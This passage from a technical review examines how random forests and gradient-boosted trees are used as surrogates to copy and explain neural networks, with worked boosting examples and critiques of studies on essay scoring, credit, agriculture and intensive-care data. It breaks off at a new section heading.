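*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (Hemenway and Wolfe, 2026) reports the most detailed test of a forest as a surrogate for large networks. It used essays by pupils in grades 6 and 8 on three writing prompts, with between 12,683 and 12,970 essays per prompt. Human markers had scored each essay for Expression and Conventions, roughly the quality of the writing and its correctness. The researchers trained six DeBERTa models as teachers, one for each combination of prompt and trait. DeBERTa is a language model that reads the text itself, and each teacher learned to predict the human score. The teachers' agreement with the human markers was between about 0.78 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

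A forest can't usefully split on raw text, so Hemenway and Wolfe described each response by 61 features. Some are plain measurements, such as average sentence length or the depth of the grammatical structure. Others are rough proxies. For example, a word counts as sophisticated if it appears on a fixed list or has more than eight letters, and the count of grammar problems covers only certain subject–verb agreement errors. Fixed formulas combine the simpler features into composites with names like "evidence strength" and "analytical sophistication".

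For each teacher, they trained a forest of 100 trees, at most ten levels deep, on 80% of the responses and measured $R^2$ against DeBERTa's scores on the other 20%. They compared the forest with three simpler surrogates, each a linear regression on a few numbers condensed from the 61 features.

| How the surrogate used the 61 features | $R^2$ over the six teachers | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of six groups chosen from writing theory | 0.33–0.57 | the responses used for fitting |
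| Averages of clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 | the responses used for fitting |
| At most eight statistical factors | 0.43–0.86 | the responses used for fitting |
| Random forest on the separate features | 0.81–0.95 | held-out responses |

The forest had the highest $R^2$ for all six teachers. Hemenway and Wolfe warn that the figures aren't strictly comparable, since only the forest was scored on new responses. This makes little difference to the ranking. The three regressions have at most ten inputs each and were fitted to nearly 13,000 responses each, so their scores on new responses would probably be close to the reported ones.

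A more serious concern is that the forest may have been compared with weak methods. The clustering step groups features that are strongly correlated in either direction, and averaging two negatively correlated features cancels them out unless one's sign is reversed first. The theory-based groups have the same problem, since the readability group includes one index that rises as text gets easier and another that rises as it gets harder. An ordinary regression on all 61 separate features would have been a fairer comparison, but the study didn't include one. The forest's lead may come from thresholds and interactions that a linear model can't represent, or merely from keeping information that the other methods discarded. Hemenway and Wolfe acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Regardless of the comparison, the forest used 61 describable properties of an essay to reproduce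 most of the variation in the scores of a network that reads the full text.

After establishing the forest's fidelity, they ranked the features by their average effect on its predictions, using a feature-attribution method called SHAP. The two traits shared most of their important features. Of the 20 features ranked highest for Expression, 17 were also in the top 20 for Conventions on the first prompt, 15 on the second and 18 on the third. Two random sets of 20 from the 61 features would share about 7. The traits differed mainly in how much each feature mattered. Vocabulary measures mattered more for Expression, while clause length, readability and control of sentence structure mattered more for Conventions.

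"Cohesion strength" ranked first for all six teachers, and "response completeness" was always near the top. Response completeness is the number of sentences, capped at five. Cohesion strength combines the word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Because both features depend on sentence count, the ranking could mean either that DeBERTa rewards well-connected prose or that it mostly rewards length.

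The last step was to compare the important features with the scoring rubric. For each trait, one researcher listed which features corresponded to which part of the rubric. Hemenway and Wolfe then calculated how much of the total importance of the top 15 features came from features on the list. The share was 90–95% for Expression and 12–18% for Conventions.

Both percentages depend on a mapping that nobody independently validated, as the researchers acknowledge. They also acknowledge that several composites were designed with the rubric in mind, so some of the match for Expression was built in. The gap between the traits is also less striking than it looks, because cohesion strength ranks first for both but counts as a match for Expression, whose rubric mentions organisation, and as a mismatch for Conventions.

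Hemenway and Wolfe give three possible causes for the low Conventions figure. The grammar features may be too crude to capture what DeBERTa responds to, the mapping may omit real connections, or DeBERTa may be scoring Conventions largely on the general quality of the response. The last possibility would worry a testing company, and the forest alone can't show whether it is true. One test would be to add grammatical errors to a few hundred essays and score them again with DeBERTa.

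### Trusting the forest only where it agrees

A forest with an $R^2$ of 0.9 over all essays can still be far off on a particular one. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, proposed checking each case separately. They trained a small network with one hidden layer, then trained a forest on the classes it chose. For each case, they computed feature contributions, which measure how far each feature moved the forest's prediction. They would trust these contributions to explain the network only if the two models agreed on the case.

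They test agreement indirectly. From the forest's training data, they take the cases that both models classified correctly and compute a typical profile of contributions for each class, using either medians or cluster centres. For a new case, they find the nearest profile. If that profile's class matches the network's prediction, they call the explanation certain.

They ran the whole procedure 50 times on each of eight public datasets, which had between 150 and 5,000 rows. With medians, the share of new cases whose explanation was certain ranged from 67% on simulated waveforms to 95% on breast cancer, and averaged about 80%. With clusters, it ranged from 74% to 97%.

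The rule compares the network with the nearest profile but never with the forest's own prediction, so it can mark an explanation as certain when the forest and the network disagree. On the German credit data, the clustering version marked 90% of cases as certain. The forest's accuracy on new cases was 81%, apparently measured against the network's classes. If so, at least 9% of all cases were marked certain even though the forest and the network predicted different classes. For such an applicant, the contributions could explain why the forest approved a loan that the network refused. Comparing the two predictions directly is simpler and prevents this.

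The network's prediction can also be wrong when the explanation is classed as "certain", as it was in 35 of the 180 such cases in the credit data. This isn't a flaw in the rule, which is meant to test explanations, but a loan officer could easily take "certain" to mean that the prediction is correct.

The forests were unusually small. Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar used as many trees as there were features, which meant four trees for the iris dataset, to avoid overfitting. Since adding trees doesn't make a forest overfit, this probably made the forests less stable with no benefit. The results show why fidelity should be measured on held-out points. On a chemical dataset with 190 compounds and 255 features, the forest's accuracy was 95% on its training data and 77% on new compounds.

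### Discarding rules from a forest

In the same period, Kim, Jeong and Ko (2021) worked on making the copied forest smaller in *Lightweight surrogate random forest support for model simplification and feature relevance*. They wanted a forest that could replace the network and explain its own predictions, so that nobody would have to run two models. They split the training data in two, trained a network on one part, and used the other only as query points, which avoids the overfitted soft labels described earlier. The forest had ten trees, each at most seven levels deep.

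Each path from a tree's first test to a leaf counts as a rule. Kim and colleagues score the rules and drop the ones with the lowest scores. Scoring a rule by itself would be unreliable, since its effect depends on which other rules are present, so they use the Shapley value, an idea from game theory that averages a member's contribution over all the groups it could join. A forest has far too many combinations of rules for this, so the method first shuffles the rules into $K$ small groups and scores each group $g$:

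$$\Phi(g) = \sum_{G} \frac{|G|!\,(K-|G|-1)!}{K!}\,T(G,g), \qquad T(G,g) = -\sum_{c} p_c(G\cup g)\,\log p_c(G)$$

The first sum runs over every collection $G$ of the other groups, where $|G|$ is the number of groups in the collection. $p_c(G)$ is the probability of class $c$ when the forest uses only the rules in $G$, so $T$ compares the forest's prediction with and without the group being scored. The program reshuffles the rules several times, and each rule's final score is the average over the groups it was in. Kim and colleagues chose 50 groups and three shuffles.

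$T$ doesn't depend on the network's outputs or the true labels. A rule can therefore be kept because it changes the forest's predictions, even if the change doesn't bring them closer to the network's. For explaining the network, it would be better to score each rule by its effect on fidelity.

One test of the method used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. $F_1$ compares the forest's predictions with the true labels. The network's $F_1$ was 90.79.

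| Rules kept | Parameters | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,286 | 90.40 |
| 70% | 7,912 | 90.44 |
| 30% | 4,898 | 89.96 |
| 20% | 3,880 | 89.33 |
| 10% | 2,459 | 81.76 |

Dropping 70% of the rules lowered the $F_1$ score by less than half a point. But a model that put everyone in the scored class would get about 86, because that class must be the lower earners, who make up about three quarters of the data. With 10% of the rules, the forest did worse than that. Its score at this size also varied from 73 to 88 depending on the number of groups and shuffles. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 300 rules remain at 10%, and consider this few enough for a person to manage unaided, which seems optimistic even if the forest were accurate.

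The 2020 workshop paper *Is the Surrogate Model Interpretable?* used an earlier version of the method, with 100 trees, on the same data. Accuracy was 85.24% with all the rules and about 84% with a fifth of them, compared with 85.40% for the teacher.

Results on five other datasets show separately how much accuracy is lost by copying the network and how much by discarding rules. The table gives accuracy against the true labels, in per cent.

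| Dataset | Network | Forest trained on true labels | Forest trained on network's outputs | The same, with 40% of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 91.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 85.2 |
| Car ratings | 98.7 | 84.8 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
| Mushrooms | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Chess endings | 99.9 | 94.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 91.7 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

Dropping 60% of the rules lowered performance by at most 2.8 points, while replacing the network with the full forest lowered it by up to 9.3. Training on the network's outputs worked better than training on true labels on three datasets, but worse on the digits. Ten shallow trees are probably too few to separate ten digits described by 216 features, whichever targets they are trained on. Kim and colleagues conclude from the census data that the forest matches its teacher more closely than boosted students do, but two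 of their three boosted students had a higher $F_1$ than the forest, which had little more than half as many parameters.

### Counting the pixels a forest tests

Romero-Gainza and Stewart (2023), in *AI-Driven Validation of Digital Agriculture Models*, used a forest to decide which parts of a field a farmer should inspect. The teacher was DefoNet, an image network that labels drone photographs of soybeans as healthy or defoliated with over 90% accuracy. The data were 97,235 images, each 108 pixels square, from five fields in Ohio. They trained a forest of 20 trees, at most 20 levels deep, on DefoNet's labels, using each of an image's 11,664 pixels as a feature.

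A farmer who doubts the network can walk to a few photographed spots and compare the plants with the network's labels, but needs to know which spots make a fair test. Romero-Gainza and Stewart reasoned that the chosen images should together make the forest test every part of the picture at least once. For any image, the forest's 20 paths show which pixels it tested. They drew images at random until the forest had tested every pixel, then removed the images that added no new pixels. They repeated this with the picture divided into coarser regions, counting a region as covered if the forest tested at least one of its pixels.

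To judge whether a test set was varied enough, they borrowed the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random draws it takes to collect all of $n$ different coupons. The expected number is

$$n\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If each image contributed one random region, covering 400 regions would take about 2,600 images. A test set that needs more than this probably contains too many similar images. The paper's test sets mostly stayed within this limit. Removing redundant images cut the number to inspect by 56% to 94%, depending on region size, and about 800 images were enough to cover every pixel.

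These savings apply to the forest, but it isn't clear that they carry over to DefoNet. Romero-Gainza and Stewart don't report how often the forest agreed with the network, and they accept that conclusions about DefoNet drawn from the forest are hard to verify. There is also reason to expect a loose match, because DefoNet slides small filters across the whole picture and can recognise a damaged leaf in many positions, whereas each test in the forest checks the brightness of one fixed pixel, which may show a leaf in one photograph and bare soil in the next. The 800 images might still be a good sample of the field, but a farmer would want to know whether they reveal more of the network's mistakes than 800 random images would.

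## How boosting copies a network one tree at a time

In gradient boosting, each new tree fits the gap between the network's output and the combined output of the earlier trees, so it can reduce the error they leave. A random forest averages its trees instead, which can't remove an error that they all share.

### Gradient descent on the copy's outputs

A neural network usually learns by gradient descent, which moves every weight a little at each step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of total error. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, applied the same idea to a model's outputs. The copy's output at each query point counts as one adjustable number, so 10,000 query points give 10,000 numbers to adjust.

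Let $t(x_i)$ be the network's output at query point $x_i$ and $s(x_i)$ the copy's. With squared error as the loss,

$$L = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(t(x_i) - s(x_i)\right)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial s(x_i)} = t(x_i) - s(x_i)$$

The direction that lowers the loss fastest moves each output towards the network's in proportion to the gap between them.

Following this direction exactly would reproduce the network's recorded outputs but give no predictions for other applicants. Friedman instead fits a small regression tree to the gaps and adds its output to the model. A correction based on some applicants then also applies to new applicants who land in the same leaf. The correction is only approximate for each applicant, so the procedure has to repeat.

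Friedman worked with a fixed set of true labels. An analyst copying a network could draw new query points before each tree and compute the gaps there, so later trees would depend less on which points happened to be in one sample.

### Four points by hand

Suppose the network takes one feature, $x$, and outputs 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 at $x$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The copy starts from the mean, 0.475, and each tree makes a single split.

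| Stage | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=3$ | $x=4$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.900 | |
| Start | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Tree 1 splits between 2 and 3 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.944 |
| Tree 2 splits between 3 and 4 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.767 | 0.900 | 0.974 |
| Tree 3 splits between 2 and 3 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.733 | 0.867 | 0.984 |
| Tree 4 splits between 1 and 2 | 0.100 | 0.167 | 0.750 | 0.883 | 0.991 |

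The first gaps are −0.375, −0.275, 0.225 and 0.425. Splitting between 2 and 3 separates the negative gaps from the positive ones. The tree then adds the mean gap on each side, −0.325 or 0.325, to the starting value.

The remaining gaps are −0.05, 0.05, −0.10 and 0.10. A second split in the same place would not reduce them, because the gaps on each side now average zero. The second tree instead splits between 3 and 4, which removes 0.0133 of the remaining squared error of 0.025, while a split between 1 and 2 would remove only 0.0033. The tree adds 0.10 at $x$ = 4 and subtracts 0.033 everywhere else. This brings the copy closer to the network at three of the points but further from it at $x$ = 2.

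The third tree moves the output at $x$ = 4 from the correct value to 0.867. A new tree lowers the total error on the query points but can increase the error at individual points. The fourth tree is the first to separate $x$ = 1 from $x$ = 2.

If the analyst had recorded hard labels instead, the targets would be 0, 0, 1 and 1. A single split between 2 and 3 would reproduce them exactly, leaving no gaps for a second tree to fit. The copy would assign the same class as the network at all four points, but its $R^2$ against the network's probabilities would be 0.665, compared with 0.944 for the one-split copy trained on soft labels. Later trees couldn't learn that the network gives a higher probability at $x$ = 4 than at $x$ = 3, because the hard labels at those two points are the same.

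### The full procedure

The example used the full output of each tree. In practice, the program multiplies it by a small number $\nu$, the learning rate:

$$s_m(x) = s_{m-1}(x) + \nu\,h_m(x)$$

Here $h_m$ is the $m$-th tree. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, call this shrinkage and say it guards against overfitting. They copied networks trained on intensive-care records by fitting boosted regression trees to the networks' soft scores with squared-error loss.

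With $\nu$ at 0.1, the first tree in the four-point example moves the outputs only to 0.4425 and 0.5075, and $R^2$ is 0.18. Most of the gap between the low and high points remains, so the next eight trees also split between 2 and 3. After nine trees, $R^2$ is about 0.80, and the tenth tree splits between 3 and 4. Shrinkage requires many more trees, but each contributes so little that a badly placed split does less harm.

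A complete run goes as follows:

1. Record the network's outputs on the query points, and set aside a fifth of the points to decide when to stop.
2. Start the copy at the mean of the recorded outputs.
3. Compute the gap between the network and the copy at every training point.
4. Fit a regression tree of limited depth to the gaps.
5. Give each leaf the value that lowers the loss most. Under squared error this is the mean gap in the leaf.
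6. Multiply the tree's output by $\nu$ and add it to the copy.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the loss on the set-aside points stops improving, then keep the version with the lowest loss there.

*Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) uses at most 300 trees, each up to six levels deep, and stops training after 30 rounds without improvement.

A boosted copy needs a stopping rule more than a forest does, because adding trees can make it worse. Trees added late can place thresholds to suit the particular query points, even though the network's outputs contain no random noise. The loss in step 7 should compare the copy with the network if the copy is meant to explain the network, and with the true labels if it will replace the network.

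### Working with scores instead of probabilities

A boosted copy adds up its trees, so one fitted to probabilities by squared error can output less than 0 or more than 1. To prevent this, boosting can build up a score $F$ that may take any value, and convert it to a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}$$

The usual loss for probabilities is cross-entropy. If the network's probability is $t$, the loss at one point and its derivative are

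$$L = -t\log p - (1-t)\log(1-p), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial F} = t - p$$

Each new tree therefore still fits the network's probability minus the copy's, but the program adds the tree's output to the score. Friedman sets the leaf values with a single step of Newton's method, a standard way of approaching a minimum. For soft labels, this gives a leaf the value

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum (t-p)}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

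where both sums run over the query points in the leaf. In the four-point example, the starting score is −0.10 and the first tree's leaf values are −1.30 and 1.30. The copy's outputs become 0.197 and 0.769, and later trees would bring them closer to the network's.

Hard labels cause a different problem with this loss because the copy's probabilities can approach 0 and 1 but never reach them. Some gap between the probabilities and the labels always remains, so later trees keep repeating the split between 2 and 3, and the copy becomes more confident than the network.

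#### Several classes

With $K$ classes, the copy has $K$ scores, and each round usually adds one tree per class. Friedman derived the target for class $k$ from true labels. The label is 1 if the example belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and the target is that label minus the copy's probability $p_k$. With soft labels, the network's probability $t_k$ replaces the 1 or 0, so the target becomes $t_k - p_k$.

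Suppose the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the copy starts at one third for each. The three targets are then 0.367, −0.133 and −0.233. With a hard label they would be 0.667, −0.333 and −0.333, so the second and third classes would appear equally unlikely. If a program accepts only hard labels, the analyst can enter each query point once per class, labeled with that class and weighted by the network's probability for it. The weighted targets for class $k$ add up to the soft-label target, $t_k - p_k$.

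#### Temperature

The temperature $T$ divides the raw scores before they become probabilities. Let $v_k$ be the network's raw score for class $k$. If the program divides both $v_k$ and $F_k$ by $T$, and multiplies the loss by $T^2$ so that the steps don't shrink, the next tree's target is

$$T\left(t_k^{(T)} - p_k^{(T)}\right) \approx \frac{v_k - F_k}{K} \quad \text{for large } T$$

The superscript marks probabilities computed at temperature $T$, and the approximation assumes that each model's scores average zero over the classes. At a high temperature, boosting with cross-entropy therefore becomes ordinary squared-error boosting on the raw scores. Tanna and colleagues use this form for their tree students.

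Fitting raw scores instead of probabilities gives more weight to errors on near-certain cases. With two classes, the difference between probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 is 2.3 on the score scale, while the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 is 0.4. The copy can therefore use many splits to separate near-certain cases when no decision depends on the difference. An analyst who wants to understand borderline loans would do better to fit probabilities.

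#### Mixing in the true labels

Tanna and colleagues weight the soft-label part of the loss by $\alpha = 0.7$ and the true-label part by 0.3. If both parts are squared errors on probabilities, the mixture has the same effect as a single target, $0.7t + 0.3y$, where $y$ is 1 if the loan was repaid and 0 otherwise. For applicant C in the table of eight loans, the network's probability is 0.60 but the loan went bad, so the target is 0.42. A copy that hit this target would refuse an applicant whom the network approves.

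They also weight each row by the entropy $H_i$ of its soft label, a measure of how uncertain the network is:

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{(H_i - 0.7)^2}{0.08}\right)$$

This weighting is meant to reduce the influence of both overconfident and nearly random rows. But with two classes, entropy can't exceed 0.693, so the most random rows get the largest weight. A row with a probability of 0.70 gets a weight of 0.91, and one with 0.95 gets 0.04. Training therefore puts little weight on matching the network where it is most confident.

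Tanna and colleagues tested the separate parts of this loss only on neural-network students, using five small two-class datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The full loss gave an AUC of 0.829, and setting $\alpha$ to zero raised it to 0.863. With $\alpha$ at zero, the student trains on the true labels and the teacher affects only the row weights, so this is hardly distillation. Tanna and colleagues report a p-value of 0.004 for the difference, but their test can't produce a two-sided value below 0.0625 from five datasets, so the evidence against soft labels is weaker than it appears.

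Tanna and colleagues' teachers also need an extra step before boosting because they are tabular foundation models, networks that take the whole training table as part of their input. For a row already in that table, the network largely repeats the row's label, giving the true class a probability above 99.9%, so the soft labels add almost nothing to the hard ones. Tanna and colleagues avoid this with five-part cross-validation like that in *Rectified Decision Trees*. Using three or ten parts made no noticeable difference on 20 datasets.

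### How depth limits interactions

Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the value of the other. A tree with a single split uses one feature, so it can't represent an interaction. Adding up hundreds of such trees doesn't change this, because all the trees that split on income combine into one function of income, and likewise for every other feature. With $M$ features, the result is an additive model:

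$$s(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \cdots + f_M(x_M)$$

Suppose a different loan network outputs 0.05 for applicants with both low income and high debt, and 0.95 for everyone else. If the four combinations of income and debt are equally common, the predictions of one-split trees fitted to these probabilities approach the values in the last column.

| Income | Debt | Network | Best sum of one-split trees |
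|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | 0.95 | 1.175 |
| high | high | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| low | low | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| low | high | 0.05 | 0.275 |

The $R^2$ is 0.67, and adding more one-split trees cannot raise it. The first row also shows that a boosted copy can output a probability outside the range 0 to 1. A single tree can reproduce the network exactly by splitting on income and then, for low incomes, on debt.

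Whether the copy needs an interaction can depend on whether it models probabilities or raw scores. An additive model of the raw score can give the four rows scores of 8.83, 2.94, 2.94 and −2.94. These convert to probabilities of over 0.999, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05, so the additive copy is almost perfect. An analyst who reports that a network "uses an interaction between income and debt" should therefore say which scale this refers to.

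In a deeper tree, each leaf applies only to cases that pass every test on its path. A path with $d$ tests involves at most $d$ features, so a sum of trees of depth $d$ can contain interactions among up to $d$ features. The six-level trees in *Pocket Foundation Models* can combine up to six features. A whole six-level tree may test up to 63 features, but each leaf depends on at most six.

The depth limit allows interactions, but the program may not find them. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 if exactly one of two conditions holds and 0.1 otherwise, with all four combinations equally common. Splitting on either condition alone leaves the mean at 0.5 on both sides, so neither looks useful as a first split. The program may split on an irrelevant feature instead, even though two levels are enough to represent the pattern.

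Boosted additive models with selected pairs, such as the explainable boosting machine, use the depth limit to keep the copy readable. Training has two stages:

1. Fit an additive model with trees that each use only one feature. The program cycles through the features with a small learning rate, so that no feature takes all the credit for an effect that it shares with a similar one.
2. Compute the gaps that remain. For every pair of features, estimate how much of the gap a simple two-way table would remove. Keep the best pairs and boost trees restricted to each of them.

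With 20 features there are 190 pairs. If the analyst keeps ten, the model consists of 20 curves and ten heat maps, and its output for any applicant is the sum of 30 values read from them. To get this form, the program has to restrict each tree to one chosen pair. Limiting the trees to two levels isn't enough, because a two-level tree can test income at the top and then a different feature on each side.

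When the targets are a network's outputs, the gaps left for the second stage are the differences between the network and its best additive copy. If modeling a pair of features together removes much of these gaps, the network probably combines those features. This inference applies only to the query points. If income and debt are strongly correlated there, the points provide little evidence for distinguishing an interaction from a curve in either feature.

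### Soft boosted trees in TNT

An ordinary tree sends each case down a single path, so a tiny change in a threshold either has no effect or moves a case to another leaf. Gradient descent therefore can't adjust the threshold. Soft trees like those Frosst and Hinton used replace each yes-or-no test with a probability of going left, computed from a weighted sum of all the features. The output is an average over all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, so it changes smoothly with every weight in those sums.

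*TNT* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), short for "tree-network-tree", uses soft trees in boosting. The framework first grows an ensemble of ordinary trees on the data and records which leaf each case reaches. A neural network then learns from these leaf positions. Finally, a boosted ensemble of soft trees learns to copy the network, taking the original features as input. The first trees are meant to handle missing or noisy values, and the last ones to make the predictions explainable.

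The final ensemble keeps the basic rule of boosting, since each tree's target is the negative gradient of the loss given the sum of the trees before it. The difference is that ordinary boosting fixes a tree once it has been added, while TNT adjusts all the trees together on small batches of data. The loss for a single case is

$$\alpha T^2(s-t)^2 + (1-\alpha)(s-y)^2$$

In this formula, the temperature only changes the balance between the network's output $t$ and the true label $y$. With $\alpha$ at 0.7 and $T$ at 1, the best value for applicant C is the 0.42 computed earlier. Raising $T$ to 2 gives the network's output about 90% of the weight and moves the best value to 0.54.

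The algorithm as printed would overshoot. Even when $T$ is 1, each tree's target is twice the remaining gap, so a tree that fitted the target perfectly would leave an equally large gap in the opposite direction. A working program has to scale the target down.

Li and colleagues tested the framework on predicting clicks in 51.8 million records of online advertisements and deaths in 38,425 intensive-care admissions. The table shows AUC against the true labels, averaged over five runs.

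| Model | Clicks | Deaths in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees alone | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Network alone | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| Boosted trees, then network | 0.814 | 0.895 |
| The same, copied into boosted ordinary trees | 0.804 | 0.869 |
| The same, copied into boosted soft trees | 0.808 | 0.892 |

The soft trees lost less accuracy than the ordinary ones, especially on the hospital data, where AUC fell by 0.003 compared with 0.026. With a different kind of forest in the first stage, the final copy reached an AUC of 0.810 on clicks and 0.899 on deaths. These scores measure how accurate the copies were, but Li and colleagues don't report how closely the copies matched the networks' outputs.

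A separate test on 569 breast tumours used a single soft tree as the copy and deleted 40% of the data values at random. The deletions lowered the AUC of a plain network from 0.967 to 0.929 and that of its soft-tree copy from 0.962 to 0.922. With ordinary trees in front of the network, the soft tree's AUC fell less, from 0.972 to 0.949, so the tolerance for missing data comes from the ordinary trees and not from the copy.

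The claim that the copy is interpretable is harder to accept. Each test in a soft tree on the hospital data weighs 22 features, which makes it about as hard to read as a hidden unit in a network. Li and colleagues instead explain the hospital copy with partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies. These plots require only a model's outputs, so an analyst can draw them for the network itself, and it is unclear what the copy adds.

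The plots also show predicted mortality rising with urine output and falling as patients receive a higher concentration of oxygen. Doctors would usually expect the reverse, since failing kidneys produce little urine and the sickest patients need the most oxygen. Li and colleagues call the findings clinically significant. These patterns could come from something odd in the data or the network, or from an error in the copy, and there is no way to tell which without a fidelity score.

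In the other illustration, heatmaps for two lung scans suggest that the boosted copy responds more to the diseased areas than the original image network does. If so, the copy might be a better diagnostic model, but it would be a worse explanation of the network, because the two models respond to different parts of the image.

### A tree for every layer in YASENN

All the copies described so far use only the network's inputs and outputs. A survey by Li, Song and colleagues (2022) of ways to combine trees and networks contrasts such methods with those that also examine the hidden layers. *YASENN* ("Yet Another System Explaining Neural Networks"), by Zharov, Korzhenkov and colleagues (2018), presents a boosting method that uses the hidden layers.

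The method fits one tree per layer. The first tree takes the original features and fits the network's raw scores, starting from their mean. The second takes the outputs of the first hidden layer and fits the first tree's remaining error, and so on up to the last hidden layer. The method excludes the final layer because that layer's outputs are the target.

Zharov and colleagues considered fitting one tree to all the layers at once, but expected it to split only on the last few, whose values are closest to the answer. Separate trees for each layer might all describe the same pattern. Boosting avoids this repetition because each tree fits only what the earlier layers' trees missed. They chose raw scores over probabilities partly because trees would need to be many and deep to copy the exponential function that converts scores to probabilities.

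The method uses the list of leaves that a case reaches, one per tree, as a code for how the network processed the case; the copy's predictions are a by-product. The first two trees in the four-point example illustrate this, although they split on $x$ and not on hidden layers. Points 1 and 2 go left in both trees, point 3 goes right in the first and left in the second, and point 4 goes right in both. This gives three codes, and cases with the same code have the same output in the copy.

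Most of the trees split on hidden units, so a code can't be read directly. A second model, which Zharov and colleagues call an inspector, describes the groups in terms of the original features. It might be a logistic regression that separates the cases with one code from all the others.

The most informative test used 25,000 film reviews, each described by which of about 6,000 words it contained. The network had two hidden layers, so there were three trees. Two of them made one split each and the third had two levels of splits, giving 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 codes. Zharov and colleagues compared two groups of more than 1,000 reviews each, both of which the copy rated almost certainly positive. The inspector relied mainly on the presence of words of praise in one group and on the absence of negative words in the other. The network seems to rate some reviews positive because they praise the film and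 others because they don't criticise it. A surrogate that gave only the final probabilities would not show this difference.

The second group is less certain than the first. The network and the copy assigned the same class to all the training reviews in the first group but to only 94% of those in the second, so the copy classified at least 60 reviews as positive that the network classified as negative. The inspector also separated the second group less well, with an AUC of 0.89 compared with 0.95. Errors accumulate because the inspector approximates the groups, which come from a copy that only approximates the network.

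Zharov and colleagues fitted the trees only to images of handwritten digits that the network classified as a 7. The resulting groups corresponded to different ways of writing a 7, and the inspectors separated them with AUCs of at least 0.996. The researchers then fitted the trees only to images that the network got wrong, and found a group that looked like both 4 and 9.

In a test with artificial data, a small network was trained on 7,500 points in two dimensions, and the copy differed most from it in regions with few points. The paper recommends withholding explanations where the two differ greatly, for instance for the worst 5% of cases, or drawing new points in such a region and fitting the trees again.

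YASENN requires access to the network's hidden layers, and it scales badly with depth. A network with ten layers and a two-level tree for each has over a million possible codes. Most would be empty, but the rest could still be too many for a person to examine.

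## How well boosted copies have performed

Most published tests of boosted copies measure accuracy against the true labels, so they help someone who wants to replace a network more than someone who wants to explain it. A copy is worth using as a replacement only if it is more accurate than the same kind of trees trained directly on the true labels, because those trees run just as fast and don't require training a network first.

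### Copies of hospital networks

Che and colleagues ran an early test in 2015 with the records of 398 patients who had respiratory failure at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. Each patient had 27 fixed features, such as the diagnosis on admission, and 21 measurements from each of four days in intensive care. The two tasks were to predict who would die within 60 days (80 patients did) and who would have more than 14 ventilator-free days, a standard measure of recovery.

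The three teachers were a plain network, an autoencoder (a network that first learns to reconstruct its own input) and an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one step at a time). The first two used all the features, while the LSTM used only the daily measurements. Each boosted copy had at most 100 trees, three levels deep, and a learning rate of 0.1. Che and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on each network's last hidden layer and trained a boosted copy on its probabilities, which made six copies per task. The table gives AUC against the true outcomes.

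| Model | Deaths | Ventilator-free days |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained on true labels | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| Plain network | 0.729 | 0.776 |
| Its boosted copy | 0.757 | 0.784 |
| Autoencoder | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| Its boosted copy | 0.738 | 0.719 |
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.772 |
| Its boosted copy | 0.767 | 0.736 |
| Best of the six copies | 0.779 | 0.786 |

All six copies predicted deaths better than the boosted trees trained on true labels. Three of the six predicted ventilator-free days worse than those trees did, including the copy of the LSTM, although the LSTM itself had outperformed the trees.

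These differences are small compared with the uncertainty. Che and colleagues repeated five-fold cross-validation five times, and each model's AUC had a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 to 0.09 across the runs. Averaging the 25 runs only partly reduces this uncertainty, because they all reuse the same 398 patients. An AUC near 0.75 estimated from 80 deaths and 318 survivors has a standard error of about 0.03. The LSTM's lead of 0.05 over the ordinary boosted trees on deaths may be real, but its copy's shortfall of 0.006 is too small to distinguish from zero. The 0.779 is also somewhat inflated because it is the highest of six results.

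Single trees fitted to the same targets had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.71, below the boosted copy of the same network in every case. Single trees trained on true labels reached only about 0.60, partly because Che and colleagues split their trees until every leaf was pure. A tree grown this way on true labels outputs only 0 or 1, so it can't rank the patients within either group. A tree grown on soft labels outputs graded scores, which gives it an advantage in AUC even if it has learned nothing more about the patients.

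The LSTM never used the fixed features, but its copy had access to them. Removing them from the copy's inputs changed its AUC by at most about 0.002, as expected if the copy was imitating the LSTM. This evidence is indirect, and Che and colleagues report no direct measure of agreement between the copies and the networks.

They hoped the copies would help doctors understand the networks, and listed the four most important features for each boosted model on each task. An early reading of mean airway pressure appears on 12 of the 14 lists. But two of those 12 belong to the boosted trees trained on true labels, so the reading may appear often because it predicts the outcome well in any model, not because of anything particular to the networks.

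### Out-of-fold labelling

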